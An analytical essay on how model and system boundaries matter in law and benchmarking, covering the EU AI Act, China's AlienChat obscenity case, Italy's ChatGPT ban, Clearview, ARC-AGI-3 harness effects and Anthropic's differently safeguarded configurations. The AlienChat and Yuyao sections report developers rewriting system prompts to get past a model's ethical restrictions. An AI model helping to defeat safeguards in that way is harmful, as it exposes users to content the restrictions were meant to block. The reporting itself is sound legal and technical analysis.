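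The strictest duties for systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to the dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. Other rules for systems already apply, including the prohibitions of February 2025 and a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) dates to 2 December 2026.

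The Act also divides supervision. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the other systems. Common ownership therefore helps decide who supervises a system, though it is a poor guide to where the system ends. Two robots with identical parts can fall under different regulators if only one robot's maker trained the general-purpose model they both use.

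## Three disputes over model and system: AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy, Clearview

Courts and data protection authorities dealt with AI products before most of these rules applied, using older obscenity and privacy laws that do not distinguish models from systems. The distinction still came up, because they had to decide which part of a product had gone wrong and who had to fix it.

### AlienChat

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that two people, known in most reports by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, launched in 2023. Users chatted with characters that they had invented or that other users had published. A large language model from a foreign supplier generated the replies. According to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the developers had connected the model to the app without a security assessment or registration.

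Police arrested Wang and Li in April 2024 after users complained. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, and about 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. Wang received four years in prison and Li eighteen months.

Sun and colleagues recount the defendants' argument that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. This argument has some technical force, because a system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and the foreign supplier's model generated every explicit sentence, usually in reply to something a user had typed. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026) reports that Wang's lawyer said the prompts were meant to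 make the characters livelier and more human. The defence also argued that the chats were private, that nobody passed them on, and that their content arose between the user and the AI, so the developers had neither produced nor disseminated it.

The court found that the developers had written and rewritten system prompts to get past the model's ethical restrictions, and that this made a continuous supply of obscene text possible. The model may always have been able to write such text, but its restrictions had kept ordinary users from getting it to do so. The court also held that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable, which gave the developers substantive control over it.

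The app's design also counted against them, because it ranked popular characters and rewarded their authors. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) adds that the rewards were in virtual currency and that some users complained of characters that kept steering conversations towards explicit sex. If those complaints were accurate, they weaken the claim that users were the source of the content.

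The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that police sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the users. The sample is good evidence that explicit output was routine among paying users, but much weaker evidence of the cause, because it can't separate the effect of the developers' prompts from that of the users' own requests. A better test would send the same user messages to the same model, once with the developers' prompts and once with neutral ones. If the obscene share stayed near 29 percent with neutral prompts, the defence would have a strong case. If it fell to almost nothing, the court's account would be hard to dispute.

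The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which heard the appeal, adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 because it found the technical issues difficult and was considering calling in experts. It held a second hearing in May and gave its final judgment on 3 December. 刘 (2026) learned the result from a defendant's family and reported it for the Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The court kept the sentences the same but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit. The report gives no reasons for the change.

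The authorities had disagreed from the start about whether Wang had produced obscene materials, disseminated them, or both. According to 刘, police detained Wang for producing them, prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating them, and the indictment was for disseminating only. The trial court accepted that private chats did not circulate in the usual sense and convicted Wang of producing only.

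Whether the charge is producing or disseminating explicit text affects how much the defendants' main argument can help them. To convict someone of producing the text, a court has to find that they shaped it, so it matters whether it came from the model or from the prompts. Disseminating, on an ordinary reading, only requires that they delivered it. Developers who put a plain chat window on an uncensored model could say they had produced nothing, but they would still have delivered whatever the model wrote.

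A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, convicted six people of producing obscene materials in a similar case, and none of them appealed. Their service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about $24,000. 法治日报 (Legal Daily)'s *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) states that more than 9,000 of 12,500 randomly chosen images were obscene. That share, over 72 percent, makes it more plausible that the defendants had built a tool for this one purpose. They too pointed to their users, who chose the characters and typed the instructions. According to Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions*, the court answered that users acted only within a framework the defendants had designed.

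Sun and colleagues conclude that their test, which places system prompts outside the model, would have led to the same verdict on AlienChat with clearer reasoning. The verdict seems to depend even less on the definition than their conclusion implies. The trial court asked who controlled the output, so it would presumably have convicted even if Wang had changed the model itself by fine-tuning it to write explicit text. Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 don't depend on the distinction either, because they make whoever provides a generative AI *service* responsible as a producer of its content. The verdict does not clear the foreign supplier, which was not on trial.

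### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. The authority's later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the inquiry to press reports of a bug in the service on 20 March. One of the Garante's complaints, unrelated to the bug, was that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting and using personal data to train the underlying model, then GPT-3.5.

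The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions, and the service returned later that month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists some of the changes OpenAI agreed to make. OpenAI made its privacy policy and existing opt-out form easier to find, and added a form that let people in the EU refuse the use of their personal data in training. It did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated personal data already used in training.

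Such data is difficult to remove because of how training works. Suppose that a web page in the training data names a dentist in Bologna and mentions her illness. During training, the network tries to predict the text of the page piece by piece, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct text a little more likely next time. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t, x_t)$$

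where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $x_t$ for the text used in that step, $L$ for the prediction error, and $\eta$ for a small number that controls the size of the adjustment. The gradient, $\nabla L$, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters the opposite way. The finished parameters are the starting values plus the sum of all these adjustments.

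If OpenAI deleted the dentist's page from its storage, it would delete $x_t$ but not the adjustment. Even if engineers had recorded the adjustment, subtracting it would not remove the page's influence, because the adjustment also changed every later training step. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain without the page from a point before the model saw it. A single page often leaves no trace that anyone could find, but the model may well reproduce a fact that appeared on many pages.

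Changing the service is far easier. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing the dentist's name, and an opt-out form can keep her page out of the next model's training data. Blocking Italian users stops them from asking about her, but a user in France still gets answers computed with the same parameters. Although the ban concerned the data of people in Italy, in practice it mainly affected users there.

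In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment on OpenAI's challenge, Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists the alleged violations: OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. OpenAI had also allegedly not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started processing personal data. *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes this allegation more broadly, as training without an adequate legal basis. The two descriptions differ because a company could have an adequate legal basis but fail to identify it before processing began.

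The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. Like the fine, this left the parameters alone.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Its reason concerned which national authority had jurisdiction, not models or systems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data across borders normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case.

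The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. It also thought that the question of which authority was competent should come first, whereas the Garante's distinction would require a court to examine the nature of each violation to answer it.

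The court annulled the decision on this ground and did not rule on the others. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, legal scholars whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, emphasise that it never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been Europe's only fine of its kind, so the legality of training on personal data remains as unsettled as it was before the Garante acted.

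The fine failed because of the date on which a subsidiary gained recognition, so defining a model more precisely would not have saved it. A sharper definition might have improved the 2023 order, though. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, so an authority that followed them and took the training complaint seriously would have had to say whether it wanted the model retrained, deleted, or left as it was with a promise about future models. The Garante could leave this vague because OpenAI controlled both the model and the rest of the system. An Italian firm renting GPT-3.5 for its own chatbot could have changed its privacy policy within a week, but it could not have retrained the model.

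The definition also affects the Garante's argument about completed violations. If training is a finished act, a failure to identify a legal basis beforehand was complete long before February 2024. If the parameters still contain personal data, every use of the model may be further processing, and the violation looks more like a continuing one. The Garante accepted that continuing violations fell under the Irish regulator's jurisdiction.

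### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the software looks for other pictures of the same person. Sun and colleagues report that by 2024 the company had collected a database of more than 50 billion facial images from public websites and social media without asking the people in them.

Comparing a new photograph with billions of others pixel by pixel would be slow and unreliable, since the same face looks different in another light or from another angle. Face recognition software therefore converts each face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. Training teaches the network to give similar lists to pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. The numbers have no obvious individual meanings. They are useful because software can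 compare two lists very quickly, for example by their cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have many more numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the network turns a photograph from a conference website into (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a new street photograph into (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both lists have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A different person's embedding might be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of only 0.48 with the street photograph. If the software treats anything above 0.9 as a match, it returns the conference photograph, and the website it came from may well include the person's name.

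The product therefore has two parts that can exist separately. The recognition algorithm is a model that can compute an embedding for any face, and the faceprint database stores embeddings the model has already computed. The algorithm alone can check whether two photographs show the same person, but it cannot identify a stranger without the database. The database is of little use for new searches if the algorithm is missing, because a different network would assign different numbers to the same face.

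Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, distinct from the data. This is a reasonable description of the software, since the same algorithm could check employees' faces against badge photographs they had agreed to provide.

The 2022 settlement of a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) draws a similar line between the database and the algorithm. According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview may not give access to the faceprint database to most private entities in the United States or, for five years, to any public or private entity in Illinois. The company may still sell the algorithm without the database to public and private customers elsewhere in the country. Clearview admitted no liability.

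This leaves the company with a good deal of business. A police department in Ohio can still search the full database, because the nationwide restriction applies only to private customers. A supermarket chain in Ohio generally cannot, but it can buy the algorithm and load it with photographs of people it has caught stealing. It could then recognise those people, but no one else, at the door. To rebuild Clearview's search engine, the chain would have to collect the photographs itself and run the algorithm on them, which is a large job but mostly requires storage and computing.

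Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia did not divide the product in this way, and concluded that the embeddings were themselves biometric data because each one remains linked to an identifiable person. European regulators found that the whole process, from mass collection to the embedding of faces, violated privacy rights. On this reasoning, deleting the original photographs and keeping the embeddings would not have solved Clearview's problem, since the embeddings make it possible to find people. The company may not operate its search engine in any of these places, whether the customer is a shop or a police force.

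How the same reasoning applies to the algorithm alone is less clear. If Clearview sold it to a European company that had lawfully gathered its own photographs, regulators would have no scraped database to object to, but they might still object to the training. Sun and colleagues describe the system as trained on scraped images. If the network itself was trained on them, some of its accuracy comes from data that the regulators say Clearview should never have collected. The American settlement lets the company keep that benefit.

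The authorities would probably have reached different outcomes even if they had agreed on what "model" means. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to privacy law, and they acknowledge that their definitions cannot determine whether an embedding is biometric data. A European regulator could accept that the database lies outside the model and still prohibit the database. The boundary was useful in the American settlement, however, because it gave the parties something specific to restrict.

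They could only do this because Clearview's software keeps faceprints in a database. A developer can also build a face recogniser by training a network with a separate output for each person it should recognise. Such a network stores what it learns about each face in its parameters, as GPT-3.5 may have stored facts about the dentist in Bologna, and has no faceprint database to restrict. If Clearview had used such a network, the ACLU would have had to stop the sale of the model or make the company train a new one to get the same protection.

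## One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Where a system stores information can affect its test scores as well as its legal treatment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports an experiment with its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a standard set of test tasks. The model scored 13.3 percent with the benchmark's official harness (the software around the model) and 38.3 percent with a harness that kept more of the model's earlier work. OpenAI changed only the harness between the two scores.

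### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The tasks are simple video games in which nothing moves until the player acts. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones.

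The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to officially score commercial models, which it accesses over a network, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them solved it completely on their first attempt.

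The score depends on how few moves the player needs. Only actions that affect the game count as moves, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the upper-median result as the baseline, $h$. A system that needs $a$ moves scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human median number of moves, which has little effect on its score because finishing at that point would earn only about 4 percent. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

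Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and a system matches the baseline on the first three, needs twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. With each level weighted by its number, the game's score is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0.25 + 5 \cdot 0}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The official score is the average over all games. People also get low scores under this method. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5 percent.

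### What the harness keeps between moves

In July, according to OpenAI, the official harness began each move by sending the model the current picture of the game and a record of earlier pictures, moves and short notes. The model reasoned privately, often at length, and replied with a move and perhaps a note. The harness then carried out the move, added the reply to the record, and discarded the private reasoning.

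In a hypothetical game, clicking a blue square turns a wall. After long reasoning, the model works out that each click makes a quarter turn, that the wall has to face a gap, and that this will take three clicks. It replies with the first click. On the next turn, it can see that it clicked and that the wall turned, but it can see its plan only if it wrote the plan in its reply. Otherwise, it has to interpret the game again before every move.

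OpenAI's first setting, *retained reasoning*, prevents this. The harness sends an identifier for the model's previous response with each request, and OpenAI's servers include the earlier private reasoning in the model's input. The plan for three clicks is still available at the second click.

The second setting deals with long games. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. The opening moves, in which a player typically learns what the controls do, disappeared first. OpenAI instead used *compaction*, in which the system summarises the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. This removes the pictures from the start of the game, but the summary can still include the fact that the blue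 square turns the wall.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It also produced about one sixth as many output tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Both settings differ between the two overall scores, so the scores don't show how much each setting contributed.

OpenAI ran this experiment itself on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score, 7.8 percent, comes from the semi-private games, so subtracting it from 38.3 percent would mix the effect of the harness with the effect of different games. The April paper describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on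 the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem when it compares the 38.3 percent with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score is official, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window allowed a run at only one level of reasoning effort. The two scores come from different models, run with different harnesses on different sets of games, so they can't show which model is better.

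### Twelve scores for Astra

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published the model's results the same day. ARC Prize tested the model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the context-management features the model's maker designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

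The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The last column gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
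| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 35.9 points. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 on the adapter. The table therefore doesn't support dividing the 98.6 percent into a share due to the harness and a share due to the model's reasoning.

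GPT-6 Astra scores 35.2 percent with no reasoning on the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with maximum effort on the adapter, a gain of 63.4 points. If effort changes first, it adds 27.5 points and the harness then adds 35.9. If the harness changes first, it adds 61.5 points and effort then adds 1.9. The harness therefore accounts for 57 percent of the gain in the first order and 97 percent in the second. Averaging the two shares would be a convention rather than a measurement, because the effect of each part depends on the other.

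The test exaggerates this pattern because scores on the adapter are so close to 100 percent that more reasoning can barely improve them. The 1.9 points therefore don't show that reasoning is useless there, and harder games might separate the effort levels again. ARC Prize also reports only one run per setting, so small differences, such as the one between 99.9 percent at high effort and 98.6 at maximum, may be chance.

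The adapter added 61.5 points even in the row for no reasoning. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to retain, so most of the gain must have come from compaction or something else about how the adapter handles the conversation. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness keeps. A run with each adapter feature switched on separately would test both guesses.

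Under the Standard harness, the score also depends on the model's own skill at taking notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, which controls moved them and the order in which it planned to act. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models but found Astra's notes unusually precise. A model that writes poor notes would lose more when a harness discards its reasoning, so the effect of the same harness differs from model to model.

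Evaluators can still compare two models by holding the harness and the games fixed. The Decoder reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent was at maximum effort, and Astra scored 62.7 percent at the same setting. If the harness also stayed the same, the 54.9-point gain comes from the change of model.

### Whether the Standard harness changed

The July and September descriptions of the harness are compatible but not identical. OpenAI wrote in July that the harness keeps moves and brief notes, discards private reasoning and cuts off the oldest messages. ARC Prize wrote in September that a model carries forward notes of its choice throughout a game. The standard instruction to models, printed in the April paper, already said that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could keep notes from the start.

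They could differ in how long a note lasts. Under July's cut-off, a note from the beginning of a long game would eventually drop out unless the model copied it into later replies. "Throughout" could mean that old notes are now kept, or only that the model can keep copying them. Because memory affects the score so much in this test, that difference could change the result.

ARC Prize's account of Astra's results mentions no change to the harness, so the harness was probably the same or nearly the same in both runs. Similar descriptions don't prove that the code was identical, but ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* points to a public repository, where anyone who needs to be certain can compare the versions used.

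### A common interface or the maker's own settings

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model learns without help from people who have studied the games, so it gives every model the same instruction and no tools. A harness that works well on familiar games may be useless on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's evidence for this comes from researchers who built harnesses after seeing only three public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, the same model scored 0 with or without the harness.

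This is a strong argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but OpenAI's settings are general features of its interface that developers also use to write software or answer customers. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used different settings, but thought this acceptable if the report made the settings and cost clear.

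OpenAI argues that it trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On this view, a test that removes the earlier reasoning is measuring a setup that OpenAI does not recommend. ARC Prize's comparison with people also supports OpenAI. It likens the test to a person walking into its testing centre with no preparation, but that person would still remember at the tenth move what they were planning at the ninth.

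A common interface can also be unequal in practice. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the two companies' models played the same games under unequal conditions. The April paper had promised official scores without any harness, but software has to send the pictures, carry out the moves and decide what the model sees next, and that software is itself a harness.

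The production configuration also has a weakness as a standard, because it keeps changing. When OpenAI launched Astra, it introduced a new method for Codex in which the model keeps notes and can search earlier parts of a long session. OpenAI said that repeated summaries can lose details, such as why a fix had failed, and planned to make the new method Astra's default within weeks. After that change, a score obtained with compaction would no longer reflect how Astra works in Codex by default.

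The Standard harness scores are more useful for judging whether Astra learns unfamiliar games better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter score matters more to a developer deciding whether to build a product on Astra, since any developer can switch on the same features. With those features on, the adapter score reflects usable capability, though only for short games with fixed rules. A developer who leaves them off has the same parameters but a less capable system.

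ARC Prize decided to publish both results for future models, with the harness labelled. This seems better than choosing one, because the gap between the results shows how much a model depends on its maker's features.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat, patrol movements, and checking its predictions against what it saw. Short-lived components like these made Weitzel doubt whether a system has a fixed boundary. ARC Prize credits the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such tools.

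### How 99.9 percent came to stand beside 7.8

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without saying that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Of the apparent 92.1-point gain, 54.9 points are the difference between the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from giving Astra the adapter and a different effort level.

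The true improvement was large even without the extra points. But the comparison also lent support to the much bigger claim that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn anything a person can. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

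OpenAI's own figure changed as well. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft for journalists gave 98.6 percent and the published announcement 99.99 percent. OpenAI called such adjustments normal and said that harness and reasoning level, among other things, affect scores. ARC Prize measured the same 98.6 percent with the adapter at maximum effort, and its best adapter result was 99.9 percent, at high effort. A disclaimer in the announcement said that scores were the highest at any effort, so OpenAI may have switched from the maximum-effort result to the high-effort one. That choice is defensible if readers know about it, but picking the best of several single runs tends to favour lucky ones.

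Software firms have published equally high scores for older models. Strands Agents, which makes a tool for building AI agents, reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The model could search its own game logs and run programs. The firm compares this result with the model's official score of 30.16 percent, but its own runs used the 25 public games. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports a perfect score for an agent using GPT-5.6, also on the public games. His company, Agno, adds that the agent had saved what it learned in earlier runs, so the games were no longer new to it.

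These results show that older models' parameters can support much better play than their official scores suggest, but the results are poor evidence of how the same systems would handle unfamiliar games. ARC Prize itself distributes a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

### Paying for a score

A system's configuration also includes how much compute it uses on each task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results from a December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of static picture puzzles. The system scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute.

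After this, ARC Prize required its reports to include cost, but the cost estimates depend on which product's price is used. Its table now gives $26 per task for the smaller configuration and $4,560 for the larger, based on the price of a later OpenAI product. Earlier estimates were based on a different one. The token counts, 33.5 million and 5.7 billion, did not change. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released to customers was a different version from the preview.

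The larger configuration produced about 170 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long per task, 13.8 minutes instead of 1.3. OpenAI must have run many samples in parallel, presumably on far more processors. A customer with fewer machines might eventually get the same answers, but it would take longer.

Astra's most expensive run used no reasoning, and its cheapest used maximum effort with the adapter. Much of the difference is probably because a system that plays badly needs more moves, and each move requires another request. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. The maximum-effort run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, averaged over 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

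All twelve Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single run. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also says that it shows only systems that cost less than that. If ARC Prize had strictly enforced the limit, it would have had no complete result for Astra to publish. A spending limit can therefore determine whether a capability shows up in a test.

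When a model runs on its maker's servers, an outside tester often has only the price as a guide to the hardware. That guide is rough, because the price includes the seller's margin and can change while the machines stay the same. Developers who run their own models can be more specific. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters solved about 76 percent of that benchmark's public evaluation tasks. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. A faster version took about 17 minutes and solved about 44 percent. Anyone with the same processor can check those figures.

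### What a test report has to state

For a score to mean something, a reader has to be able to tell what system produced it and under what conditions. The report should state at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort and any safeguards that were active, since the same parameters can give different results with and without them
- the version of the harness, the instructions and tools it gave the model, and what it kept, summarised or discarded between steps
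- which tasks the tester used and how many, and whether the model, its designers or an earlier run had already seen them
- the scoring rule, any limits on moves, time or spending, and how unfinished tasks counted
- how many runs the tester made at each setting, and how it chose the one it reported
- the tokens used, the time taken, the cost with the date of the prices, and the hardware if the tester knows it

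ARC Prize's reports already contain much of this, including replays of individual games, but repeated runs would also show how much a score varies by chance. Company announcements often give less detail. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not give the number of questions in one of its internal tests. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told her he isn't surprised when scores shift before a launch, because the model version, harness and grading are usually still changing in the final days. He wants companies that revise a published score to say which of these they changed.

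## The same parameters with different safeguards: Claude and GPT-6 Astra

A test report should describe a system's safeguards because they can hide an ability that the parameters still support. For example, on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes them as two configurations with identical parameters. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anything Mythos can do that Fable won't is a capability withheld from general users.

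### One system or two

Trained refusals are part of the parameters, so any copy of the parameters includes them. Other safeguards are separate software, such as a classifier that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. The supplier may relax the classifier for customers it has checked. Fable and Mythos have the same parameters, including the trained refusals, so the difference between them must come from the surrounding software and access rules. Under Sun and colleagues' test, they are one model in two systems.

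There may be more than two systems. At launch, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards for verified life scientists but said it would relax the cyber safeguards for verified security teams only "in the near future", so the name Mythos covers more than one configuration. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use some of Mythos 5.1's capabilities through Claude Security, a product that only scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

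The general product can also contain a second large model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the previous version, Fable 5, automatically handed certain risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 probably does something similar, since its system card has a section on "fallback behavior". Someone who tested Fable 5 on difficult chemistry might have been grading Opus 4.8 without realising it.

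Fable and Mythos are clearly two systems in a hacking test, but they should be close to a single system in a mathematics test, because few of the questions resemble what Fable's classifiers look for. They may still differ slightly in mathematics, since Anthropic accepts that the classifiers block some harmless requests.

Anthropic treats versions with the same parameters but different safeguards as one when it applies its risk thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, and judges that it falls short of CB-2. The European Commission similarly refuses to consider safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

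A buyer, however, has to choose between different products. A software firm that wants to find flaws in its own source code can use Fable 5.1, which allows this at every access level. A laboratory whose work triggers the biology classifiers needs Mythos and has to pass Anthropic's checks first.

### Which Claude was tested

For each evaluation, Anthropic chooses whether to test Mythos, to measure the model's underlying abilities, or Fable, to measure what the public gets. It also used a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. The table lists some findings from the September card and the configuration used for each.

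| Finding | What Anthropic tested | What the finding describes |
|---|---|---|
| The model falls short of CB-2 | Final Mythos 5.1 in automated tests, generally an earlier helpful-only version in exercises with people | The model's abilities, partly by inference from a related version |
| An influence-campaign test gave an inconclusive result, with a score in the range for concern | A helpful-only version | Ability when the model rarely refuses |
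| Undesirable answers to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than in recent Claude models | Mythos 5.1 | Mainly the trained refusals |
| Harmful requests were handled better on the claude.ai website | The model with the website's system prompt | The model plus one outside safeguard |
| No evidence of a critical-severity way past the safeguards | Fable 5.1 | The released product |

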